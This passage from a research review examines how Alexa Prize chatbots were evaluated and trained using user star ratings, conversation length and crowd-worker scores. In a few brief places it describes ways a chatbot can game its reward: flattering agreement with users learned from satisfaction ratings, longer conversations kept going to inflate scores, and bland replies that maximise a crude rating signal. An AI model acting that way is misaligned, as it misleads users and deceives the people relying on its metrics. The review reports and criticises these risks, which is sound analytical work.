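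The figures in brackets are the margins of the confidence intervals. A typical refusal was "I'd rather not talk about that". Stanford called this avoidance, but it is closer to what Cercas Curry and Rieser called polite refusal, so the two groups agree more than it seems from their labels.

Using the person's name helped when the bot declined, but made things worse when it asked why. Paranjape and colleagues suggest that a question addressed to someone by name pushes them to defend themselves. The bot knew users' names only if they had chosen to give them, and these users may have been more cooperative to begin with, but that can't easily explain why using their names made the question less effective.

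*Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users* (Li, Soylu and Manning, 2021) tested four types of reply, with or without the user's name and a change of subject. According to Stanford AI Lab's summary, changing the subject reduced repeat offences by as much as 53%, and adding the name reduced them by about another 6%. Asking why increased them by 3%, empathy reduced them by 3%, and confrontation had no significant effect.

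This differs from the 2020 results, in which changing the subject without using the person's name didn't help. The summary doesn't explain the difference. But in both analyses, the best approach was to decline politely, use the person's name and change the subject.

A lower rate of repeat offences could mean that users had hung up. Li and colleagues therefore also measured how many turns passed before the next offence and, if there wasn't one, how long the conversation lasted. Changing the subject lengthened the conversations in which users didn't offend again, so it wasn't merely driving people away.

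The most effective reply may still set a poor example. Stanford AI Lab warns that because most voice assistants have a female voice by default, having them politely sidestep abuse could reinforce expectations of how women should react to it. One of the empathetic replies, which slightly reduced repeat offences, ended with "Sorry to disappoint", an apology to the person who had been offensive.

### What a star rating could detect

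Deflection served users when it kept the bot from giving medical advice or helped an unpleasant conversation recover. When Alana couldn't answer a question and offered a fun fact instead, users could enjoy the fact but still didn't get their answer. The fact mostly helped the conversation flow, and perhaps raised the score.

Star ratings don't separate these cases well. Paranjape and colleagues found that ratings were lower when the bot used either the stock apology or the GPT-2 fallback more often. They point out that the bot used either one only when it had nothing better to say, so the low ratings may reflect the bot being stuck rather than the fallback itself. An A/B test between the two fallbacks could show which one users preferred, but not whether they knew that the bot had failed to understand them.

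Users also forgave or overlooked many errors, and a misunderstanding they never noticed couldn't lower their rating. Stanford AI Lab found that many users expressed no dissatisfaction after the bot made an error, and that some patiently corrected its mistakes about the world.

Ratings are even harder to interpret when users are abusive. Conversations containing offensive remarks tended to get lower ratings, but some of these users may have set out to provoke the bot and rate it badly. Li and colleagues preferred to count repeat offences because star ratings measure the whole conversation. Other measures of user approval have the same weakness. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021), a review of safety problems in chatbots, describes an experiment in which a bot answered every unsafe remark with a non-sequitur and human evaluators still found users highly engaged.

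Cercas Curry and Rieser also warned in 2018 that systems learning from customer satisfaction ratings may come to agree with the user "regardless of what is factually or morally right".

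## What the conversation logs show about the ratings

The teams kept transcripts of their chatbots' conversations, along with any ratings users gave. Researchers could then look for what high-rated conversations had in common and read them to judge whether they deserved their ratings.

### The conversations nobody rated

Fang analysed a month of Sounding Board's logs, during which the team kept the bot's conversation rules the same. Fang left out conversations with fewer than three user turns, since most of those seemed to have started by accident. Users rated 68,453 of the remaining conversations, or 43%, and gave them an average of 3.65 stars.

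The missing 57% could change that average a lot. If the users who didn't answer would have given one star less than those who did, the average for everyone would be about 3.1. The logs can't show what ratings they would have given. Alexa asked for the rating after the user said "stop", and someone who has just given up on a bot that keeps mishearing them may not want to answer another question. But annoyed people often like to complain, so they may have been more willing to answer. Some users probably didn't answer because it was inconvenient, since the rating buttons that Amazon later added to devices with screens raised the share of rated conversations.

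Missing ratings can mislead even a team that only wants to compare two versions of its bot. Suppose the old version confused some users, who gave it two stars. The new version confuses such users so badly that they leave without rating it. The average rating goes up because it no longer includes their low scores.

### What went with a high rating

Fang's software labelled what the user and the bot were doing in each turn, such as asking a question or turning down a topic. For each label, Fang calculated the number and share of turns in a conversation that had it, and correlated both with the star rating across 41,076 conversations. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

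| What happened in the conversation | Correlation of the number of turns with the rating | Correlation of the share of turns with the rating |
|---|---|---|
| User goes along with the bot and doesn't react negatively | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| User accepts a topic | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Bot discusses a topic | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| User asks a question | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.09 |
| User rejects a topic | 0.03 | −0.10 |
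| Bot negotiates what to talk about | 0.09 | −0.10 |
| User shows no interest in the bot's material | 0.03 | −0.17 |

Long conversations contain more of everything and also tend to get slightly higher ratings, so the middle column misleadingly suggests that rejecting the bot's topics is a slightly good sign. Someone who chats happily for 60 turns might reject four topics, while someone who leaves after six turns might reject two. That is 7% of turns for the first user and 33% for the second. Dividing by the length of the conversation removes most of this effect.

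Conversation length correlated only weakly with the rating. Fang found a correlation of 0.15 for the total number of turns, and Alana's team found 0.11 in its own data. Choi, Ahmadvand and Agichtein found 0.095 in 5,044 rated conversations with Emory's 2018 bot (*Offline and Online Satisfaction Prediction in Open-Domain Conversational Systems*, 2019).

The strongest correlation with ratings in the table, 0.24, is for users who follow the bot without complaint. Fang took this as a sign that letting the bot lead was a reasonable strategy as long as users stayed interested. But the label applies only when the user doesn't react negatively, and Fang designed it to capture satisfaction, so we should expect it to correlate with higher ratings. Cheerful users may also be easier to lead and rate more generously. And Sounding Board was better at presenting its own material than at handling requests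 (it coped badly with users who wanted to tell it a story, for example), so users who took the lead had worse conversations. Any of these could produce the correlation even if users didn't enjoy being led.

Fang also combined the labels to predict ratings. A model using all the labels had an R-squared of 0.07 on conversations not used to train it, meaning that it accounted for 7% of the variation in ratings. The labels for the user's turns alone predicted ratings just as well. Adding the words that users spoke and how much they talked raised R-squared to 0.10, compared with the 0.02 Fang got from length alone. This is still very low, since a model with an R-squared of 0.10 has a typical error of about 1.33 stars, compared with 1.40 for always guessing the average.

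Some of the remaining variation comes from the users themselves. Fang cites a finding by Tartan, another team in the contest, that users in a great mood gave 1.4 stars more on average than unhappy users, a difference as large as the standard deviation of Sounding Board's ratings. An earlier analysis by Fang's team found that extraverted, agreeable and open-minded users tended to give higher ratings. A bot has little control over these factors, though it may be able to improve a user's mood.

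Ratings also varied by subject. For 2017, Ram and colleagues report average ratings of 3.60 for science and technology and 2.14 for the arts. Fang used a model trained on ratings to compare the sources of Sounding Board's material. Surprising facts and amusing thoughts scored highest, while politics, technology news and practical tips scored lowest. A team following these results would have its bot tell more fun facts and less news, regardless of what the team thought users should hear about.

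Fang also checked how well a rating for a whole conversation applies to one part of it. Crowd workers read 250 pairs of extracts, each pair on the same topic but from different conversations, and guessed which extract the user would have rated higher. The users' actual ratings had a correlation of only 0.05 with these guesses, compared with 0.21 for a neural model that Fang had trained on the same kind of ratings. Thousands of ratings together therefore contained some information about what makes a good exchange, even though a single rating was a poor measure of any particular exchange.

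### How often experts disagreed with users

*Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (Liang, Zou and Yu, 2020) examined 3,608 conversations between the chatbot Gunrock and the public in 2018. All were about films and ten turns long, so differences in length and subject couldn't explain differences in the ratings. Users gave five stars to 44% of the conversations, four to 18%, three to 16%, two to 11% and one to 11%. Ratings in online reviews of products and holiday rentals are similarly concentrated at the top of the scale.

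An expert read 50 of the conversations that users had rated five stars and gave 27 of them four stars or fewer. This is weaker evidence against the user ratings than it seems, because five stars was the maximum and the expert could only disagree by rating lower.

Their second test was fairer. Two researchers compared about 400 pairs of conversations and picked the one in each pair that would make them more likely to come back if they were the user. Liang and colleagues then checked whether users had also rated that conversation higher.

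| Gap between the two user ratings | Pairs on which the experts preferred the lower-rated conversation |
|---|---|
| 1 star | 45% |
| 2 stars | 38% |
| 3 stars | 22% |
| 4 stars | 16% |

Random guessing would disagree with the experts 50% of the time, so a one-star gap was almost useless for predicting which conversation they would prefer. Even when one user gave one star and another gave five, the experts preferred the one-star conversation about one time in six. These figures exclude pairs on which the experts couldn't decide.

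The two experts agreed closely with each other, with a kappa of 0.83 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But this shows only that they shared a standard, not that they were right and the users were wrong. Both were researchers who had worked on conversational systems, and the lead expert had spent more than a year on an Alexa Prize team. They could recognise a misunderstanding or a clumsy change of subject, but they couldn't know whether the user had been laughing.

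Finch and Choi ran a similar check in *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020), using 100 conversations with Emory's bot from the 2020 contest, 20 at each star level. One of the two researchers, who had more than three years of experience in the field, rated the same conversations from transcripts. Agreement between this expert and the users (kappa) was just 0.13, or 0.22 when the researchers reduced the scale to low (one or two stars) and high. The expert was also harsher, averaging 2.4 stars to the users' 3.0, and gave only three conversations five stars.

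The expert also scored how relevant the bot's replies were. Conversations that users rated one star averaged 2.2 for relevance, and those rated five stars averaged 3.3. Users tended to give higher ratings when the bot stayed on topic, but not consistently, as three-star conversations scored lower for relevance than two-star ones.

Liang and colleagues treated such disagreements as noise in the users' ratings. Finch and Choi suggested instead that an outsider can't accurately infer from a transcript how the user experienced the conversation. If the goal is for people to enjoy themselves, Finch and Choi have the better argument, since only the user knows whether they did. An expert is a better judge of whether the bot followed what the user was saying.

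Users' comments are another check on the star ratings. Choi and colleagues took 20 comments from users at each star level, and one annotator marked each comment as satisfied or dissatisfied. All the comments from users who gave one or two stars were dissatisfied, as were 80% at three stars, 40% at four and 15% at five. The ratings clearly reflected how these users felt, but a seemingly neutral three stars usually came with a complaint, and even four stars often did. The sample is small, though, and fewer than 1% of the users who rated the bot left a comment. Dissatisfied users may have been more likely to comment.

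### Cleaning the ratings

Liang and colleagues wanted to find bad conversations automatically, but a rating that might be wrong by several stars was little help. They turned to comparisons because most people find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score each consistently. Amazon's researchers had seen this in five of their own studies, where people gave several socialbots the same number of stars but still had a clear order of preference.

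Their model gives each conversation a score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

probability that A is better than B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal and about 88% if A is ahead by 2. Teaching the model to give sensible scores is difficult because the users' ratings are so unreliable. Liang and colleagues did it in three stages.

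1. **Learning what a normal conversation looks like.** They took real conversations and replaced one remark in each with a random remark from another conversation. The model, built on a language model called BERT, learned to tell the real conversations from the spoiled ones. This stage used no ratings at all.
2. **Smoothing.** For each conversation, they found the 50 that the model considered most similar and used the average of their ratings in place of the original. A single eccentric rating then had much less influence.
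3. **Removing suspicious ratings.** They estimated how much each original rating helped or hurt when the model tried to match the experts' verdicts on 200 pairs. They dropped the ones that hurt and trained the model again on the rest.

The third stage uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit for a joint result. In principle, this means training the model on every possible subset of the other ratings, with and without the rating being valued, and averaging the difference it makes. With thousands of ratings that would take far too long, so Liang and colleagues replaced the full model with a simpler one for which an exact formula exists. The calculation then took less than five seconds.

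One five-star rating that this method flagged came from a user who wanted to talk about the Harry Potter films. Gunrock asked for the name again, said it didn't know any films by that name, and changed the subject to superheroes. The user named Superman. Gunrock asked for that name again too, and the user said "stop i gotta go".

It's hard to believe that this conversation went well. The user may have been polite, or amused by the muddle. Alexa may also have misheard the rating, since users spoke it aloud. Ram and colleagues report that people checked all the ratings by hand for the 2017 semifinals, which suggests that Amazon took such errors seriously.

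On 203 new pairs, the finished model agreed with the experts 89% of the time, compared with 64% for a model trained to predict the raw star ratings as numbers and 73% for one trained on raw ratings in pairs. Most of the improvement came from the first two stages, which raised agreement to 84%. Simply adding the 200 expert verdicts to the pairwise model's training data raised its agreement only from 73% to 75%.

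These results show that the ratings contained a good deal of usable information about what experts prefer. But the method also used the experts' verdicts to choose which ratings to discard. If a user enjoyed a conversation that the experts would have disliked, the method could discard that rating as an error, which would raise its accuracy score. The finished model saves labor by imitating two experts' judgments, but nobody tested whether it predicts what users enjoy better than their raw ratings do.

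### Amazon's case for averages

Amazon didn't dispute that individual ratings were unreliable. In *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems*, Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues (2018) report a standard deviation of 1.5 stars across all the 2017 bots and low agreement between users. They point out that one person might give a bot five stars for being funny while another finds it ignorant. But they argue that the average over many thousands of ratings is still a good measure of a bot.

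Ram and colleagues compared the ratings with other measures of quality, such as the share of a bot's replies that were incoherent, how long its conversations lasted and how long it stayed on one subject. They combined these measures into one score, which had a correlation of 0.66 with user ratings, and took this as evidence that the "wisdom of crowds" was a reasonable way to evaluate chatbots.

That figure compares bots. Venkatesh and colleagues calculated one combined score for each bot and compared it with the bot's average rating, so the correlation rests on about 15 points, one for each bot in the contest. With so few, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9. For single conversations, the best of Amazon's models for predicting ratings reached only 0.35. (MILABOT's reward model reached 0.19 on its own data.)

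Fang makes the same distinction, and it explains why the results for length look so different.

| Comparison | Between bots | Between single conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Length and user rating | 0.81 (median duration) | 0.15 (turns, Sounding Board); 0.095 (turns, Emory's 2018 bot) |
| Best combined measure or model and user rating | 0.66 | 0.35 |

Bots whose conversations tended to be longer had clearly higher average ratings. But among conversations with the same bot, length predicted ratings very poorly. Venkatesh and colleagues treat the pattern across bots as if it also held for individual conversations when they conclude from the 0.81 that longer conversations are more likely to get high ratings. A team that believed this might try to raise its score by making it harder for people to end a conversation.

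The 0.66 may also be partly circular. In the example Venkatesh and colleagues use to explain their combined score, a bot gets a point for each of ten measures on which it comes close to the top two bots. Two of these measures are average user ratings, and user ratings also determined which bots counted as the top two. If they calculated the 0.66 this way, they were partly comparing the ratings with themselves.

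Better evidence for Amazon's position comes from the employees who helped choose the 2017 wildcard. Ram and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between the employees' ranking of the bots and the public's. Venkatesh and colleagues recruited more than 2,000 Alexa users to rate how engaging the bots were, and the correlation with ordinary users' ratings was also 0.93. These people had their own conversations and answered a different question, so the agreement is impressive. But the 2017 bots varied a great deal in quality, which makes ranking them much easier than choosing between two versions of the same bot.

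Averaging also removes only the errors that differ from one user to the next, as when one user is grumpy and another is generous. If nearly everyone fails to notice that the bot has misunderstood them, collecting more ratings won't make the average less misleading.

### How many ratings a team needed

Students who changed their bot wanted to know whether its rating had gone up. Suppose the change really added 0.1 stars. The standard formula gives the number of ratings they needed for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this:

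ratings per version = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² ÷ (difference)²

With Fang's standard deviation of 1.4, detecting an improvement of 0.1 stars takes 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.4² ÷ 0.1², or about 3,100 ratings for each version. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. If only 43% of users leave a rating, the team needs more than 7,000 conversations per version. An improvement of 0.2 stars would need a quarter as many.

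Sounding Board collected about 2,300 ratings a day in the month that Fang studied, so this test would have taken about three days. Emory's 2018 bot collected its 5,044 ratings in two weeks, so the same test would have taken about 17 days. The team could test only one change at a time unless it split its users further.

A team in a hurry might have stopped after 500 ratings for each version and kept the one with the higher average. If the real difference was 0.1 stars, it would have picked the worse version about one time in eight. That is better than guessing and tolerable for a single decision. But students who rewrote their bots every week for months were probably acting on many differences too small to measure, and would have kept some changes that did nothing or made the bot worse.

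### Users and judges

People who paid closer attention to the bots gave lower ratings. In 2017, the average across all users was 3.0. Those who had talked to the same bot at least twice gave 2.8, and the volunteers whom Amazon asked to rate engagement gave 2.4. Amazon's employees rated the bots 20% lower than the public did. Perhaps novelty raised the public's ratings at first, or perhaps people are stricter when asked to evaluate something. Since the groups mostly agreed on which bots were better, a lower average alone wouldn't have changed who won.

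The judges in the finals sometimes disagreed with the users. Alana had the highest user rating on the last public day of the 2017 contest but came third in the final. Gunrock's win as a wildcard in 2018 also went against the users' ratings.

This may be partly because they judged different things. A user could leave after two minutes of trivia and give five stars. Conversations in the finals lasted much longer, so it was easier to notice when a bot ran out of material or kept changing the subject.

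Chance may also have played a large part. According to Fang, in 2017 each finalist had two conversations with each of three people, and three judges scored every conversation, so a bot's final score came from 18 marks for six conversations. If the judges' marks varied as much as Sounding Board's user ratings did, the average of 18 independent marks would have a standard error of 0.33 stars. Judges were probably more consistent than the public, but three marks for the same conversation aren't independent. Each average user rating came from far more conversations, but there was no way of knowing what any particular user had meant by the stars.

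## Training on the ratings: experiments with live users

A team could have an algorithm learn from every rated conversation at once, instead of comparing a few versions of its bot by hand. Ram and colleagues reported that teams with a strong method for choosing between candidate replies made significant gains in ratings and conversation length, so the response ranker was a promising component to train this way. In 2017, the teams behind MILABOT and Alana trained their rankers on users' star ratings and tested them on the public.

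### How MILABOT chose a reply

At each turn, MILABOT's 22 reply models proposed responses. Alicebot and Elizabot were old-fashioned template-based programs. Other models searched Reddit, Google results or readers' comments in the Washington Post, and a few wrote new sentences with neural networks. One supplied facts, and another, Initiatorbot, asked questions to open a new subject. When a user mentioned having two rabbits, the candidates included "Hurrah! Two is a good number of rabbits", "bye doggie", and a fact about the names for male and female rabbits.

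Some replies, such as the answer to a question about the bot's name, always took priority. Otherwise, a neural network scored each candidate reply and the bot spoke the highest-scoring one. The network used 1,458 features of the conversation and the candidate, such as which words they shared and which model had produced the reply.

Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)*, explain why they wanted this choice to take later turns into account. If a user asks about politics, a joke may please them for one turn, but they may be disappointed when the bot can't discuss the subject. A news item may please them less at first but lead to factual questions that the bot can answer.

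The team trained the scoring network in five ways. The annotator policy came first, and the other four started from a copy of it.

| Policy | The team's name for it | What it learned from |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator policy | Supervised AMT | Paid workers' scores for single replies |
| Reward-model policy | Supervised Learned Reward | A reward model's predictions of users' stars |
| Star policy | Off-policy REINFORCE | Users' stars, divided among the turns |
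| Star policy with reward model | Off-policy REINFORCE Learned Reward | Predicted stars in place of real ones |
| Simulator policy | Q-learning AMT | Predicted annotator scores in simulated conversations |

### What the paid annotators overrated

Serban and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker read up to four lines of a conversation and four possible replies, then scored each reply from 1 (inappropriate) to 5 (excellent). The team collected 199,678 scores.

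The team read through them and found that workers often overrated generic replies. A line like "What other reasons come to mind?" makes sense after almost any remark, so it is hard to fault. A bot that always talks like this soon becomes tedious, but the workers saw only a few lines and never had to continue the conversation.

The team lowered these scores by hand, changing every 5 to a 4 for four models that mostly produced generic lines, including Alicebot and Elizabot. They also took a point off replies containing only very common words. These corrections relied on the researchers' own view of good conversation. An algorithm trained on the raw scores would have learned the workers' bias.

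On worker scores that the team had kept out of training, the annotator policy's choices averaged 2.63, compared with 2.25 for a simple heuristic. The heuristic used an answer from Evi, Amazon's question-answering service, when there was one and an Alicebot reply otherwise. Workers had still rated about 46% of the annotator policy's choices poor or very poor, either because the network chose badly or because none of the candidates was good.

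### A reward model for the stars

The workers' scores might not match what users wanted, so the team also built a reward model to predict a conversation's star rating from any one of its turns. The team had 4,340 rated conversations and used 3,255 for training and 1,085 for testing. The model was a linear regression with 23 inputs, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The team averaged five versions of it.

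The model's mean squared error was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for always guessing the average rating, so it explained about 3% of the variation. Its rank correlation with the real ratings was 0.19. Serban and colleagues attribute the weak predictions to the small dataset and the many other influences on a rating, such as speech recognition errors. The model also had no data from users who left without rating.

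The model was even less useful for choosing replies than the 0.19 suggests. Fourteen of its inputs described the user's last remark or the conversation so far, such as whether the user sounded negative and how many turns had passed. These inputs are the same for every candidate reply at a given moment, so in a linear model they add the same amount to each candidate's score and can't change which one scores highest.

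Only the other nine inputs could affect the choice of reply. They covered the annotator policy's assessment of the reply, the reply's length and whether it was generic. The model could therefore predict a low rating after a user said "silly", but it was of very little use for choosing the next reply.

To make the reward-model policy, the team adjusted the annotator policy's network until its scores were close to the reward model's predictions.

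### Dividing one rating among many turns

The star policy learned directly from the ratings. Its algorithm, REINFORCE, goes through recorded conversations and makes each of the bot's replies more likely in future, by an amount that depends on the reward for that turn. Because an earlier version of MILABOT held these conversations, the algorithm also corrects for the difference between the two policies, giving more weight to a recorded reply if the new policy is more likely to choose it than the old one was.

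Users gave one rating per conversation, but the algorithm needed a reward for each turn. The team used this rule:

reward for a turn = 0 if the user's next remark is negative

reward for a turn = final rating ÷ number of turns, otherwise

Suppose a user rates a ten-turn conversation 4 but says "that's stupid" after the bot's sixth reply. That reply earns 0 and each of the other nine earns 4 ÷ 10, or 0.4, for a total of 3.6.

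Giving no reward to a reply that angers the user is reasonable, since the angry remark is useful evidence about that reply, but the rule can overlook an earlier mistake. For example, the bot might mishear a question and change the subject in its fifth reply. If the user tries again and loses patience when the sixth reply politely asks them to repeat themselves, the rule rewards the fifth reply and gives the sixth nothing.

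The rule also doesn't distinguish among the other replies. A joke that made the user laugh earns 0.4, as do "OK, but can you elaborate a bit?" and a false statement that the user believed.

Comparing different conversations reveals another problem:

| Conversation | Reward for each turn without a negative reaction |
|---|---|
| 4 turns, rated 2 | 0.50 |
| 10 turns, rated 4 | 0.40 |
| 20 turns, rated 5 | 0.25 |

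Each reply gets a share of the conversation's rating, so a reply in a short, poor conversation can earn more than one in a long, excellent conversation. A reply gets no credit for leading to a good exchange later.

The rewards are never negative either, since the lowest rating is 1. Training slightly reinforces even a reply in a one-star conversation, unless the user immediately reacts badly to it. The reply becomes less likely only if training reinforces competing replies more.

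With enough data, some of these errors would average out, because good replies should appear more often in good conversations. The team had only about five thousand rated conversations for this.

The resulting policy strongly favoured Alicebot's generic replies, and Serban and colleagues describe it as risk averse. The reward rule may partly explain this, since a bland reply seldom provokes an angry remark and so usually keeps its share of the rating. Starting from the annotator policy probably contributed too, because that policy also chose Alicebot often.

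### Practising on simulated users

The simulator policy didn't use star ratings as its reward. Serban and colleagues built a rough simulation of a conversation, which worked like this:

1. The simulator picks a moment from a recorded conversation.
2. The policy chooses one of the candidate replies.
3. The annotator policy's network predicts how a paid worker would score that reply. The reward ranges from −2 for very poor to +2 for excellent.
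4. Another model predicts what kind of remark the user would make next. It chooses among ten types, such as a question or a rejection, and also predicts the user's mood and whether the remark is generic, which gives 60 combinations.
5. The simulator picks a random recorded conversation in which the user has just made that kind of remark, and continues from there.

The policy was trained with Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward from each choice. It could try replies that the real bot had rarely given and learn to recover when one went wrong.

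The simulation was crude. The 60 combinations didn't include the topic, so a simulated user could switch from films to dogs from one turn to the next. The policy could learn how to respond to a rejection, but not how to develop a subject. It also gave little weight to later rewards, since under the settings the team tried, a reward three turns later counted for at most an eighth of an immediate one.

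Still, the simulator policy chose Alicebot less often than the other policies did, and more often chose search results, newspaper comments, facts and Initiatorbot's questions. At 347 points in simulated conversations, it offered a fact where the annotator policy would have used an Alicebot line. Serban and colleagues call this risk tolerant, because a specific reply can interest the user more than a bland one but can also miss the point badly.

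The team also ran its other policies in the simulator. The reward-model policy averaged −0.73 per reply, close to the −0.87 for choosing at random, while the annotator policy averaged −0.15. *The Bottleneck Simulator* (2018), a later paper on the same experiments, takes this as a sign that the reward model performed poorly. But the simulator used predicted annotator scores as its reward, so the result could also mean that users and annotators wanted different things, which only a test with real users could settle.

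### A misleading estimate

Before the live tests, the team used its recorded conversations to estimate the rating each policy would get. The calculation was roughly this:

estimated rating = average over conversations of the sum, over turns, of (new policy's probability of the recorded reply ÷ old policy's probability) × reward for the turn

By replacing each reward with 1, the team could also estimate how many turns a conversation would last.

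| Policy | Estimated rating | Estimated turns | Rating ÷ turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star policy | 2.45 | 10.08 | 0.24 |
| Simulator policy | 2.08 | 8.28 | 0.25 |
| Annotator policy | 2.06 | 8.19 | 0.25 |
| Star policy with reward model | 1.29 | 5.02 | 0.26 |
| Reward-model policy | 0.94 | 3.66 | 0.26 |

The star policy led by 18%. Serban and colleagues warned readers not to make too much of this, because the estimate was biased and they had trained only the star policy to maximise it.

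The last column divides each policy's estimated rating by its estimated number of turns. The result is nearly the same for every policy and slightly lowest for the star policy, which led only because its conversations were estimated to last more turns. The estimated ratings therefore had little to do with the quality of the replies.

That number isn't a good forecast of conversation length either. It rises whenever a policy gives higher probabilities to the replies the old bot used, so a policy could improve its estimated rating even if those replies were no better than the alternatives. The lowest estimate, 0.94, is below the worst rating a user could give.

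Researchers later found similar gaps between predicted and real quality when they trained language models against reward models.

### The first live test

From 29 July to 6 August 2017, MILABOT assigned each user at random to one of the five trained policies or the heuristic. The team left out ratings from people who had already rated the bot. Each policy got about 200 ratings.

| Policy | Average rating | Lines per conversation | Negative user remarks |
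|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator policy | 3.15 (±0.20) | 30.3 | 5.4% |
| Star policy | 2.86 (±0.21) | 37.5 | 6.3% |
| Heuristic | 2.86 (±0.22) | 31.8 | 5.6% |
| Star policy with reward model | 2.84 (±0.23) | 34.6 | 6.9% |
| Annotator policy | 2.80 (±0.21) | 34.9 | 8.1% |
| Reward-model policy | 2.74 (±0.21) | 27.8 | 6.5% |

The margins are at the 95% level, and the number of lines includes both speakers, so 37.5 lines is about 19 turns each.

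The star policy learned from thousands of ratings but did no better than a simple heuristic. The reward-model policy scored lowest, 0.12 stars below the heuristic, though that difference is well within the margin of error.

The annotator policy shows the risk of testing a bot on the kind of score it learned from. It had beaten the heuristic by 0.38 points on the paid workers' scale, but users rated it 0.06 stars lower than the heuristic. There were so few user ratings that the policy might have been slightly better, but probably not by anything close to 0.38 stars.

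The star policy had the longest conversations. Serban and colleagues took this as evidence that the conversations were highly engaging, but also suspected that some users were repeating themselves in the hope of a better answer. Longer conversations weren't consistently rated higher. Under all six policies, users gave higher average ratings to conversations of fewer than 10 lines than to those of 10 to 19 lines, though each average is based on only 30 to 70 ratings.

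The simulator policy did best of the six, and the team reported that its lead was statistically significant. They used a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. Judging by the published margins, a two-tailed test would put its lead over the star policy right at the usual 5% threshold and its lead over the heuristic just outside it. Neither test accounts for the team having singled out the best of six policies, whose lead is often partly due to luck.

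### Two more tests

The team tested its two leading policies again, with more ratings for each.

| Dates in 2017 | Star policy | Simulator policy | Ratings for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 July to 6 August | 2.86 (±0.21) | 3.15 (±0.20) | About 200 |
| 6 to 15 August | 3.06 (±0.12) | 2.92 (±0.12) | About 600 |
| 15 to 21 August | 3.03 (±0.18) | 3.06 (±0.17) | About 300 |

The order reversed in the second test, and in the third the policies were almost level. Neither difference was significant. (The full report also gives a total of 800 ratings for the second test, which doesn't fit with 600 for each policy. The margins of error fit 600.)

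Serban and colleagues suggest that the audience had changed. The first test took place during the American summer holidays, when more children were probably using the bot. As schools reopened, the audience may have become older and less tolerant of risky replies. More users had also tried rival bots by then, and may have expected games or better conversation on particular subjects.

This could explain the second test but not the third. There should have been even fewer children by late August, yet the simulator policy caught up. For that result, the team suggests that users may have wanted to discuss different topics or grown tired of the star policy's bland replies, or that the tests may have been too small to show which policy was better.

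The tests were small. If the true difference was 0.14 stars, as measured in the second test, the team would have needed about 1,800 ratings for each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Chance alone would cause three results to differ this much only about one time in 25, so the audience may have changed too. But the team chose the simulator policy for further testing partly because it did well in the first test, and if that result was lucky, the later ones would also look like a decline.

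Averaged across all three tests, with more weight given to the more precise ones, the simulator policy scored 0.01 stars lower than the star policy, with a margin of error of ±0.13. The two may have been equally good, or one may have been slightly better, so these results don't show whether training on stars or on paid workers' scores worked better.

Serban and colleagues made the stronger claim that both policies substantially improved on all the others. The first test gives some support for this in the case of the simulator policy, but the star policy only tied with the heuristic in that test. The star policy's higher scores in later tests don't show that it beat the heuristic, because the team didn't test the heuristic again and had warned against comparing scores from different periods.

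The simulator policy's best result was 3.15, the score that put MILABOT above the semifinal average. The same policy scored 2.92 in the next test. In almost the same week, Alana averaged 3.3 (Papaioannou, Curry and colleagues, 2017, *Alana*).

The two policies talked differently. In the first test, the simulator policy's replies contained an average of 1.98 noun phrases, compared with 1.45 for the star policy, a rough sign that they were more specific. The simulator policy also drew a slightly smaller share of negative remarks in all three tests, though these differences were within the margins of error. A designer might clearly prefer a bot that takes risks with specific replies to one that plays safe, or the reverse, but the star ratings in these tests showed no clear difference between them.

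### Alana's attempts to learn from ratings

Alana's team divided up the rating more simply. It treated every reply in a conversation rated 4 or 5 as a good example and every reply in one rated 1 or 2 as a bad example, and left out conversations with ratings in between. A reply from a bad conversation therefore counts against similar replies, which avoids one flaw in MILABOT's rule. But a good reply in a bad conversation still gets the wrong label.

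The team first trained a linear ranker on about 60,000 examples. Papaioannou and colleagues report that it labelled 69% of new examples correctly, though some of that accuracy could have come from detecting unhappy users by what they had just said. In a live test, the trained ranker averaged 3.28 stars over 272 conversations, compared with 3.26 over 191 for the team's hand-written formula.

The difference of 0.02 stars is too small to support Papaioannou and colleagues' conclusion that training on ratings can continuously improve a bot. If these ratings varied as much as Sounding Board's, the margin of error was about 0.26 stars either way. The result still suggests that the algorithm could match a formula the team had tuned by hand.

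### Using conversation length instead

In *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation*, Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon (2018) asked whether Alana needed the ratings. The team had recorded more than 200,000 conversations, but users had rated only about half of them. The length of every conversation was known, and Amazon wanted conversations to be long as well as engaging.

The team also had doubts about the ratings. Shalyminov's doctoral thesis, *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2020), illustrates the problem with a conversation they recreated. The user asks about Bob Dylan, gets a correct answer and says "I love him!" The bot asks what else the user likes, hears "cooking", and replies with a fun fact about how much pizza Americans eat. The example has a rating of 2. The final reply could easily have annoyed someone who wanted to talk about cooking, though the rating may look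 harsh for a conversation that mostly went well.

The team measured how ratings and length related to each other and to users' spoken reactions, such as "that's pretty cool" or "sounds dumb".

| | Correlation with rating | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.11 | |
| Turns with positive feedback | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| Turns with negative feedback | 0.04 | 0.49 |

Shalyminov and colleagues found the 0.67 correlation promising and took it as support for using length to measure satisfaction. But the correlation with complaints is nearly as strong, and longer conversations have more room for both praise and complaints. Fang avoided the same problem by using shares instead of counting turns. If length mainly reflected satisfaction, complaints should become rarer as conversations get longer, but these counts can't show whether they did.

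The team then built a neural ranker that scored a candidate reply between 0 and 1, based on the reply and the last three turns from each speaker. The team trained one version on ratings and another on conversation length, each with 500,000 examples. For the length version, it labeled replies from long conversations as good examples and replies from short ones as bad.

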